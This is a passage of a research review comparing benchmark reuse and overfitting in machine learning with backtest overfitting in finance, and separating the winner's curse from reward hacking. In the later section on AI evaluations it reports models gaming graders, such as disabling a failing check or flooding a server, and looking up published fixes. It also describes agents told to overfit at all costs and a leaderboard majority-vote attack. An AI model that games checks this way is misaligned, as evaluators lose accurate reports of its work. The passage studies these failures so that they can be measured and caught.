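$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

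Here a is accuracy in percent. Both slopes are above 1, so a one-point gain on the old images came with a larger gain on the new ones. If later models had scored higher by fitting quirks of the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

To explain the fall in absolute scores, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

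S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they came from. The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test set, the second is any difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error, which was only about one point. The second bracket was very sensitive to small choices. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily human labelers had matched each image to its class. Average accuracy on the three versions was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The new images in the main comparison were probably just harder.

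This design can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Such inflation would matter little when choosing between two models, but a lot when deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use. Rankings also aren't always stable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites later work in which scores on original and recreated test sets were uncorrelated or even inversely correlated.

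Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each contest's test set at random into a public and a private part, so both come from the same population. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, but see their score on the private part only when the contest ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

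In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal, even though one contest had more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the submissions with the highest public scores, where inflation should be worst, it was typically under one point. In many contests, a more sensitive test still found more gaps between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions. The five contests with large gaps had obvious problems. One had a split that wasn't properly random, one had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

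The Kaggle study compared scores and deliberately excluded changes in rank, because a little noise can reorder contestants when many are nearly tied. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) credits the study with showing that the public ranking predicts the private one, which goes somewhat beyond what the study measured.

### Large test sets and similar models

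The formulas from finance would predict much of this. Researchers mostly score ImageNet models on a set of 50,000 images, where an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.19 points. Among 10,000 equally good and independent models, the luckiest would be expected to score 3.86 standard errors too high, or about 0.75 points. The winner's curse barely matters next to the differences between the real models in Recht and colleagues' study, which ranged from 21% to 83%.

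That calculation assumes that nobody designed a model in response to earlier scores. Using those scores can inflate results far more. Suppose the hidden answers are all yes or no. A cheat submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% and submits their majority vote. Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. Mania, Miller and colleagues note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that a simple strategy of this sort can inflate a score by about √(k/n) on n examples, compared with √(log k/n) for k models fixed in advance. With 5,000 submissions and 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the inflation is 32 percentage points for the cheat and 1.3 for the fixed models. Real benchmarks have behaved much more like the case with fixed models, for which there are several explanations.

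Mania and colleagues argue that reuse does little harm because real models make similar mistakes. Across all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If two models fail on the same images, a lucky draw of images raises both scores and can do little to put one ahead of the other. Correlation between trading strategies reduces the inflation of backtest results for the same reason. By the standard calculation, researchers could score about 257,000 models fixed in advance on 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. Allowing for the similarity raised the number of models at least fourfold.

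Similarity was even higher when Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for neural-network designs: its candidates agreed on about 97.5% of images. This result is relevant to learned feature search, but designs for one image task are a narrow family, and generated metrics may not resemble one another so closely.

### The Ladder

Another explanation is that researchers pay attention only to clear improvements. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) turned this habit into a rule for contest leaderboards. The organizer fixes a step size η. If a submission's error is more than η below the lowest error shown so far, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps showing the previous one.

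Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. The rest of the time, a contestant learns only that the score did not change. Contestants can therefore react to only a few possible sequences of feedback, and Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score grows at most as (log k/n)^{1/3}, while the error of ordinary leaderboards can grow as √k. The drawback is that contestants get no accurate score for submissions that fail to improve on the best. If researchers also ignore failures and build on clear successes, they are unintentionally following something like the Ladder.

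Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a limit to this explanation. Many current benchmarks report several criteria, and different users weight them differently, which means that many more submissions can be "best" under some weighting. They prove that, in the worst case, the required test set grows as √k if the number of criteria grows even as slowly as log k. This is the same rate as when an analyst can ask for accurate scores on everything.

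Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a strategy like the majority vote above. When the leaderboard revealed every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion, the attack produced an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score, the figure was 49%. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Still, rubrics and sets of learned metrics have many criteria, so experience with single-score leaderboards is weaker evidence about them.

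### Why a short description limits overfitting

The remaining explanation counts how many models the researchers could have described, not how many they tried. Before anyone looks at the n examples in the selection set, fix a finite set M of descriptions and a procedure that turns each description m into a model h_m. Suppose the error on each example is between 0 and 1. Write R for a model's true average error and R̂ for its measured error. Each h_m is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies to it:

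$$P\big(|\hat R(h_m) - R(h_m)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The probability that at least one of the |M| models misses by more than ε is at most |M| times as large. Set that total equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that has a description in M has a measured error within ε of its true error. This holds even if an agent reacted to thousands of scores while searching for the model. The table gives ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

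| What the search can return | 50,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Any five metrics from a fixed list of 30, equally weighted | 1.2 | 3.9 | 31 |
| Any prompt of up to 32 tokens | 6.2 | 20 | no guarantee |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and the last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A 32-token prompt holds at most about 530 bits of information. The labels of 5,000 pictures in ten classes take up about 16,600 bits, so the prompt can't contain them. The bound is still loose, at 20 points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish that produces a model that scores well by chance. People and language models writing in ordinary technical shorthand use far fewer strings.

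How short a description can be depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who fell asleep at the moment when the test set was created. This expert knows everything discovered before then and nothing discovered since. A technique such as batch normalization, which came later, has to be spelled out, because it may have become popular precisely by doing well on the test set. Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known ImageNet models for this reader and estimated their lengths at 362 to 1,032 bits, depending on the model and the method of counting. For one of the models, ResNet-152, the shortest estimate implied a true error of at most 7.4%, when the measured error was 4.5%. (An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses.)

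### Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiments with research agents

An AI agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of the validation scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the description-length explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They chose eight tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, generating images, modeling language, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each task had a validation set, which served as the selection set, and a holdout set that no agent saw.

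An explorer agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited training code, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever it reached a new best score, the researchers recorded a checkpoint. Another agent then read the explorer's logs and summarized the strategy in a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh agent received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code, and tried to reproduce the model.

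The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. At both prompt lengths, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the language-modeling task, a strategy with about 30 non-default choices could be compressed to 16 tokens without hurting performance, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when details such as the batch size no longer fit. With a blank prompt, the fresh agent only about matched the explorer's first attempt.

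In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited the explorer's feedback to a one-bit version of the Ladder, which reports only whether each submission improved. On all eight tasks, the explorer did as well on the holdout set as it had with full scores, or slightly better, so the exact scores apparently helped it little.

The one-bit version also gives a direct guarantee for the explorer's own model, whereas the prompt experiment covers only the fresh agent's copy. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the explorer's j-th best-so-far model depends on the validation set only through the positions of the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. For the seventh model, those positions can be chosen in about 14 million ways, which gives a bound of 4.7 points with 5,000 examples.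 A sharper inequality for accuracy scores reduced the bounds on the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout were at most 1.9 points.

The 5% tolerance in the prompt experiment makes some of its successes weak evidence that the prompt carried the strategy. On the sentiment task, a blank prompt gave 91.1% accuracy, which is within 5% of the 94.3% that the one-bit explorer eventually reached. On the gene-expression task, the corresponding figures were 61.8% and 74.9%, so a pass there is much better evidence.

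### When the agents were told to overfit

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, gains that come from overfitting should disappear after compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer the validation examples and told it to maximize validation performance at all costs. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the explorer scored more than 10% better on validation than on holdout, typically because it had trained on the validation examples.

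For all 38 of these gains, fresh agents with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score. They also fell that far short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which were false alarms. But training on the answers is a blatant form of overfitting, and a test with a 5% tolerance could easily miss a search that inflated its score by two or three percent.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models in a program-writing search exploited the evaluation by producing code tailored to the benchmark, even though they were given no adversarial instructions.

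In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that seemed to overfit on their own. Earlier agents working on Kaggle contests had got worse when they searched for longer. The researchers reproduced the problem with agents that chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. Between 24 and 72 hours of search, these agents' average standing against human contestants fell from the 56.8th percentile to the 56.3rd. When the researchers fixed the split and hid the scoring from the agents, the average standing rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th over the same period. Choosing the final model on the reused data did almost as well as choosing it on unseen data.

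They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the decline. But part of that noise consisted of lucky splits that let worse solutions survive selection, which is the winner's curse. Reuse did little harm once the scores were reliable.

### Which conditions hold elsewhere

Short descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because mined factors are short too. AlphaGen's formulas have at most 20 symbols. If there are 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50²⁰ possible strings, and the luckiest could have a Sharpe ratio of up to about 5.6 over five years with no real predictive value. The realistic figure is lower, because many of the strings are invalid or near-copies. With the same number of possible descriptions, accuracy measured on 50,000 images would be off by less than 3 percentage points. Short descriptions help only if there is enough data, and a factor miner can't get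 another fifty years of prices. Arora and Zhang give stock prices as an example of data for which nobody can make a new test set.

Finance also lacks a stable source of independent examples. Markets change, partly because other traders find the same signals, whereas ImageNet's photographs stay the same when someone builds a better classifier. Background knowledge also helps less in finance. An engineer knows from many other datasets which ways of training a network tend to work, while most of the formulas a factor search can generate are implausible. A language model adds knowledge to the search, but its training data may cover the test years. Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert, it could then turn a few words such as "buy chipmakers" into a strategy that relies on hindsight. The only condition finance meets fairly well is a trustworthy metric, since returns after costs are close to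 what investors want.

An evaluation feature fitted to a few dozen human ratings does not meet the size condition. Suppose the score is the percentage of thumbs up and thumbs down that a measure predicts correctly. With 80 ratings, the bound for choosing five metrics from a fixed list of 30 is 31 percentage points, and the bound for the seventh improvement in the one-bit Ladder would be 37. The fixed-list calculation can cover AutoMetrics' bank of existing metrics, but not its generated judges, because a language model writes them after seeing some of the human feedback.

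These are worst-case limits, and the actual inflation on small selection sets may be much lower. But the reassuring results come from large sets. Even on the preference task in Bertran and colleagues' study, the closest of the eight to learned evaluation, the explorer had 160,000 training pairs and 5,000 validation pairs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier work that found frequent drops from validation to test scores when datasets had about 1,000 examples or fewer. The drops were no worse after longer searches.

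Well-known benchmarks can also be too small. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. For 10,000 submissions fixed in advance, the bound on 100 tasks is 25 points.

Human ratings are often not independent draws either. Eighty ratings from four people may contain little more information than a much smaller number of ratings from many people, a problem similar to that of the Kaggle contest with seven human subjects. The population can also shift, because developers keep changing the system whose outputs people rate. Learned evaluation does better than finance on background knowledge. A language model encodes a fair amount about what makes a reply helpful, so many of its candidate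 metrics will have some merit, and a search among them depends less on luck.

The hardest condition to meet is that the metric be trustworthy. If raters favor length, a search could arrive at the three-word rule "prefer longer replies," which a fresh agent could reproduce perfectly. The rule is an ideal result by the description-length argument, but a short description protects against fitting noise and doesn't correct a flaw in the ratings.

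## The view that reward hacking exploits flaws in a measure, which is a different failure

On this view, reward hacking comes from flaws in the measure, whereas the best-known failures of mined factors come from luck. For example, a search that settles on "prefer longer replies" because the raters favor length has made no statistical mistake. A more careful search would not remove the flaw, which lies in what the raters reward. The supporting work comes mostly from researchers in reinforcement learning and AI evaluation, though none of them argues the whole case. One of the clearest experiments comes from finance.

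### How selection picks up flaws as well as noise

In this argument, an observed score is the sum of true value, flaw and noise. Suppose a program compares 50 candidate metrics, and the three parts vary independently among them, with normal distributions around zero and standard deviations of 2 points for true value, 2 for the flaw and 1 for noise. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25, so the winning score averages 3 × 2.25 = 6.75 points. Each part contributes to that average in proportion to its variance.

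| Part of the score | Standard deviation among candidates | Winner's average on the selection set | Winner's average on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Flaw | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6.75 | 6.00 |

An evaluator who checks the winner on fresh data sees the score fall by only 11%, even though more than half of the original score was error. A larger selection set hardly helps, because even with no noise the winner would average about 3.2 points from true quality and 3.2 points from flaws in the measure.

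Statistical shrinkage based on ratings alone has the same limitation. Eight ninths of the variance in these scores persists on fresh data, so a James–Stein estimate would keep eight ninths of the winning score, although only four ninths of it is real.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for how much the winner's score overstates its quality:

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;K(N)$$

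V is the variance of the total error, including both flaw and noise, and λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Here V is 5 and λ is 4/9, so the overstatement is 3.75 points, which matches the table. The winner's curse therefore covers both flaws and noise, in the sense that they affect selection in the same way and differ only in what happens afterwards.

### A definition with no noise in it

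Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. They consider an AI system that could follow various policies, meaning rules for how to act, and two reward functions that score its behavior. One is the true reward and the other is a proxy for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

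J is a policy's expected total reward, which already averages over all the luck in the environment, so a lucky backtest is not hacking under this definition. The switch from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward however much data the evaluator collects.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it gives 1 to a robot that cleans only the attic and 0 to a robot that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the second robot. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a robot higher than one the owner prefers, even though it ignores the kitchen.

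That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a system can adjust those frequencies in small steps. Except in those two cases, some small adjustment raises one reward's sum and lowers the other's.

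With a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect proxy that is safe and still useful. This matters for learned evaluation because a metric that only ranks five finished chatbots has far fewer chances to go wrong than one a developer uses in training. The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues concede that it counts reversals an optimizer would be unlikely to find, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

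### Where the winner's curse fits in Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types.

In the regressional type, choosing high values of a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In the extremal type, selection pushes into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. The causal type occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure, but the students haven't learned more. The adversarial type involves another party with different aims. In the standard story, the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and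 some people bred cobras to collect the money.

The winner's curse is the regressional type of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure in this type as the goal plus normally distributed noise. Their "noise" is the entire difference between measure and goal, so it includes both the flaw and noise rows of the table above. They consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Both can be true, because an evaluator who knows the size of the error can discount the winning score but can't remove the error from the winner. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) says that overfitting can itself count as an instance of Goodhart's law.

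So overfitting and reward hacking overlap more than the simplest version of the third view implies. The view is better supported for the other types, because even many ordinary outputs reveal little about extreme ones, and the causal and adversarial types begin only when someone acts on the measure.

### When a larger search makes the result worse

With normally distributed errors, a larger search still finds better candidates. If the program in the example compared 10,000 metrics instead of 50, the winner's true quality and its flaw would each rise from 3 points to about 5.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a larger search improves true quality depends on how common extreme errors are.

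A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues model the score as true utility plus an independent error and study the average utility of candidates who score above a threshold. If the error has very light tails, as a normal distribution does, and true utility has no upper limit, this average keeps rising as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and utility has sufficiently lighter tails, it falls back to the average of all candidates, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from one very large error than from high utility or a moderate amount of each.

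Suppose, for example, that in a search for metrics, the candidates' true quality follows a standard normal distribution and there is no noise, but one candidate in 10,000 has a bug that adds a huge random amount to its score, regardless of its quality. The search will always select the candidate with the largest bonus from the bug.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the bug | Winner's average true quality | Average without the bug |
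|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 4.4 |

A developer who tried the search with 100 candidates would probably see nothing wrong, but with 100,000 candidates, the search does no better than choosing at random. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that a rare error can similarly be invisible when selecting the best of N answers at small N, but eventually eliminate the whole benefit of selection as N grows. Halving the error's frequency doubles the range of N over which the search is guaranteed to look safe.

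It is unclear how often real measures have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score replies during training, using 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 chatbot replies. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, and both models were small by current standards.

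Even when errors have light tails, middling candidates can get the highest scores if the error depends on true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is usual in practice. Suppose again that quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the others have no error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to the middling candidates, because a large error is much more common than exceptional quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a worse case, in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where quality is lowest. Raising the score threshold then drives the quality of the selected candidates towards its minimum, so picking the top scorer is worse than choosing at random.

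These theorems apply to errors of any kind. Noise can have heavy tails too, and Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns do. But testing on fresh data will catch a winner that scored well because of extreme noise, and will not catch one that scored well because of a bug in the scoring.

### A strategy with tomorrow's returns

Gençay's planted strategy shows that a flaw can completely evade tests for luck. The trading system contains a deliberately leaky feature, tomorrow's return, which its language-model agent can't select. Gençay put this feature directly into a strategy and ran it alongside strategies without the leak on a panel of 453 large US stocks.

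| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted strategy | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Holding all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Random weights | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Momentum, without leakage | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Luck can't explain the planted strategy's score at any realistic number of trials. Over five years, a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 is about 78 standard errors above zero. The best score expected from luck alone, measured in standard errors, grows roughly as √(2 ln N), where N is the number of independent trials. A search would therefore need something like 10^1,300 trials of worthless strategies for its best score to average that high.

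Gençay reports that the strategy also passes the test for the probability of backtest overfitting. The results table gives no figure for that test, but a pass is expected, because the planted strategy has the next day's return available every day and so should rank first in both halves of every split. This result counts as strong evidence against overfitting, which is correct because the strategy isn't overfitted.

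The example is deliberately extreme, and any experienced investor would suspect a Sharpe ratio of 35. Gençay says a two-digit ratio should make a reviewer doubt the information behind it. But if a subtler leak raised a worthless strategy's ratio to 2.5, the result would look like an ordinary success and would still comfortably pass the deflated test after a hundred trials over five years. Gençay's defense is to prevent the agent from accessing features that use future data. The study treats this as a complement to counting trials, since neither can replace the other.

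### Finance has persistent flaws too

One reply is that the planted strategy is part of the finance record. Traders have long worried about flaws that survive on new data, and they treat guarding against them as part of the same discipline as guarding against overfitting.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe several such flaws in tests of language models. Look-ahead bias occurs when later information leaks into a test, which can happen through the model's training data or through a web search that returns pages edited after the test period. Cost bias comes from ignoring trading fees, delays and the expense of running the model. Survivorship bias arises when a dataset leaves out companies that went bankrupt or left the market. Suppose 90 of 100 companies survive and return 8% on average, while the other ten lose 60%.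 The true average return is 1.2%, but a dataset of survivors shows 8%, however large it is.

Their list also includes two flaws that would be familiar to anyone who evaluates chatbots. A model can produce a convincing story that the evidence doesn't support, and its training may have rewarded confident answers over honest uncertainty. An evaluation that rewards fluent, confident analysis can therefore measure how persuasive the analysis is instead of how well the evidence supports it.

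Practice lags well behind these warnings. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that Kong and colleagues reviewed, 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and 1.2% acknowledged survivorship bias. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, mostly on trading agents and factor mining with language models, using a single checklist that included costs, leakage and the number of trials. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51% deducted no costs and 9% reported a result adjusted for multiple tests. Only five deducted costs, controlled for leakage and also reported the number of trials. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those did not control for this. Language models coded the papers, and Zhang sells research tools in this area, but a script checked every supporting quotation against its source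 paper.

This reply is partly right. The evidence from finance covers more than multiple testing, and it does predict that automated searches will run into persistent flaws. But researchers correct those flaws by checking the date on each piece of data, adding the bankrupt companies back in and estimating what each trade would have cost, rather than by applying a formula. Each check depends on a record outside the backtest, such as a list of delisted companies. When human raters share a bias, an evaluator may have no such record to consult.

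### Loopholes in AI evaluations

AI evaluators have found flaws that closely resemble the ones in finance. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a review of old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for the validity of a measurement.

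One of their two categories, solution contamination, is almost the same as look-ahead bias. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix old bugs in public software whose later versions contain the fixes. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's o3 model looked up newer code to see how someone else had solved the problem. A programmer facing a new bug can't do that, just as a trader can't look up tomorrow's closing price.

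The other category, grader gaming, means satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini turned off a failing check in a program instead of fixing the cause. In a cybersecurity test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular weakness to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this as a success.

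Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. Models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on the hacking benchmark Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. It was 4.8% on NIST's internal version of CVE-Bench, the test with the server. These figures are lower bounds because the review tool could miss cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

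The pattern matters more here than the rates. Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks, as one would expect if the tasks were at fault rather than one lucky run. NIST also mentions an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A formula that uses only the number of trials and the noise in the scores leaves out the capability of the system being tested.

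These graders were written by people, though, and nobody has shown that learned feature search produces more loopholes than human authors do.

### What fresh data can settle

An evaluator can separate the two failures by scoring the winner on the selection set, on fresh data with the same measure, and with a better measure of the real goal. In the example with 50 metrics, and with a perfect measure of the goal, those scores would average 6.75, 6.00 and 3.00. The drop from 6.75 to 6.00 comes from luck, which finance's formulas estimate, and the drop from 6.00 to 3.00 comes from the flaw in the measure. A gain that disappears when the same measure scores fresh data from the same population is probably due to the winner's curse. If the gain remains but a better measure doesn't show it, the measure is at fault.

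Whether reward hacking differs from overfitting depends on what the evaluator keeps the same when retesting. Suppose four raters happen to like bullet points, and a search finds a metric that rewards bullet points. New ratings from the same four people will confirm the metric, but ratings from 40 other people may not. The raters' taste is a flaw in the measure if the raters stay the same, and mostly noise if they are replaced.

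## Whether automatically found factors really fail on new data

The comparison with AI evaluation starts from the premise that mined factors do badly on new data. Finance researchers have argued about this for years, partly because "fail" can mean several things. On later data, a factor might earn nothing, earn less than before, earn a return too small to tell apart from luck, or lose its profit to trading costs. Each kind of failure would support a different prediction about learned metrics. Most of the evidence concerns factors that people found and published in journals, although some newer studies test purely automatic searches.

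### The case that most factors fail

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that the usual threshold, a t-statistic of about 2, is too low when researchers have tried so many factors. About one worthless factor in 20 reaches it by luck. They want new factors to exceed 3.0, which about one worthless factor in 370 does, and they conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Their argument concerns the standard of evidence and doesn't show what the factors went on to earn.

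Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 factors with methods that limit the influence of very small companies. Of these, 65% had t-statistics below 1.96, and 82% were below 2.78, a threshold that allows for multiple testing. Among factors based on trading frictions, such as how easily a stock can be bought and sold, 96% missed even the lower threshold. But a factor that fails isn't necessarily a fluke. A real pattern that exists only among tiny companies will look weak when those companies count for less, and large investors can't use it.

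Two studies test this more directly by following strategies after their backtests. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) examined 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, a website for writing and testing trading programs, each with at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variance in the later ones. Noise in the later results accounts for some of this weak relationship, since a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Even if the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests had measured them perfectly, the backtests would have explained only about 11% of the variance. A more informative result is that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose creators had run more backtests.

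Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 strategies sold by investment banks with the strategies' performance after launch. The median Sharpe ratio was 73% lower after launch. Banks have an incentive to launch the strategies with the best backtests, so this is close to a direct measurement of how strategies chosen for their backtests perform on new data, although markets may also have changed.

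### How a 35% success rate became 82%

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hou and colleagues. It counts a factor as replicated if its average return is significantly above zero, and it shows how each of the paper's choices changes the share of factors that replicate.

| Step | Share replicated |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
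| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Drop factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return due to market exposure | 82.4% |
| Add a strict correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model in place of the strict correction | 82.4% |

Most of the difference comes from two steps of about equal size. One is a set of technical choices, such as comparing the top and bottom thirds of stocks instead of the top and bottom tenths. The other is the adjustment for market exposure. One well-known factor buys stocks that move little with the market and sells short those that move a lot. The theory behind it predicts a raw return near zero or even negative, but a positive return after allowing for the portfolio's exposure to the market. Hou and colleagues' test counts that result as a failure and Jensen and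 colleagues count it as a success. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how many factors were flukes. (Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.)

They found that the factors' average market-adjusted return fell by 47%, from 0.49% a month in the periods that the original studies covered to 0.26% afterwards. About 83% of the factors still had positive returns after those periods, and about 83% also had positive returns in data from before them. Market-adjusted returns in other countries were similar in size to those in the US.

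Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the factors with the highest original returns stayed ahead. Each extra 1% of original return went with an extra 0.57% on average in the earlier data, but only 0.26% in the later data. If the original returns had been pure luck, both slopes would have been zero. Their model, which allows for ordinary luck but not for data mining or competition from other traders, predicts a slope of about 0.9. So the original returns contained real information, but the highest ones overstated how well those factors would do on other data. The lower slope in the later data is consistent with a change after investors learned about the factors, although the two comparisons don't cover exactly the same factors.

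### Mined factors against published ones

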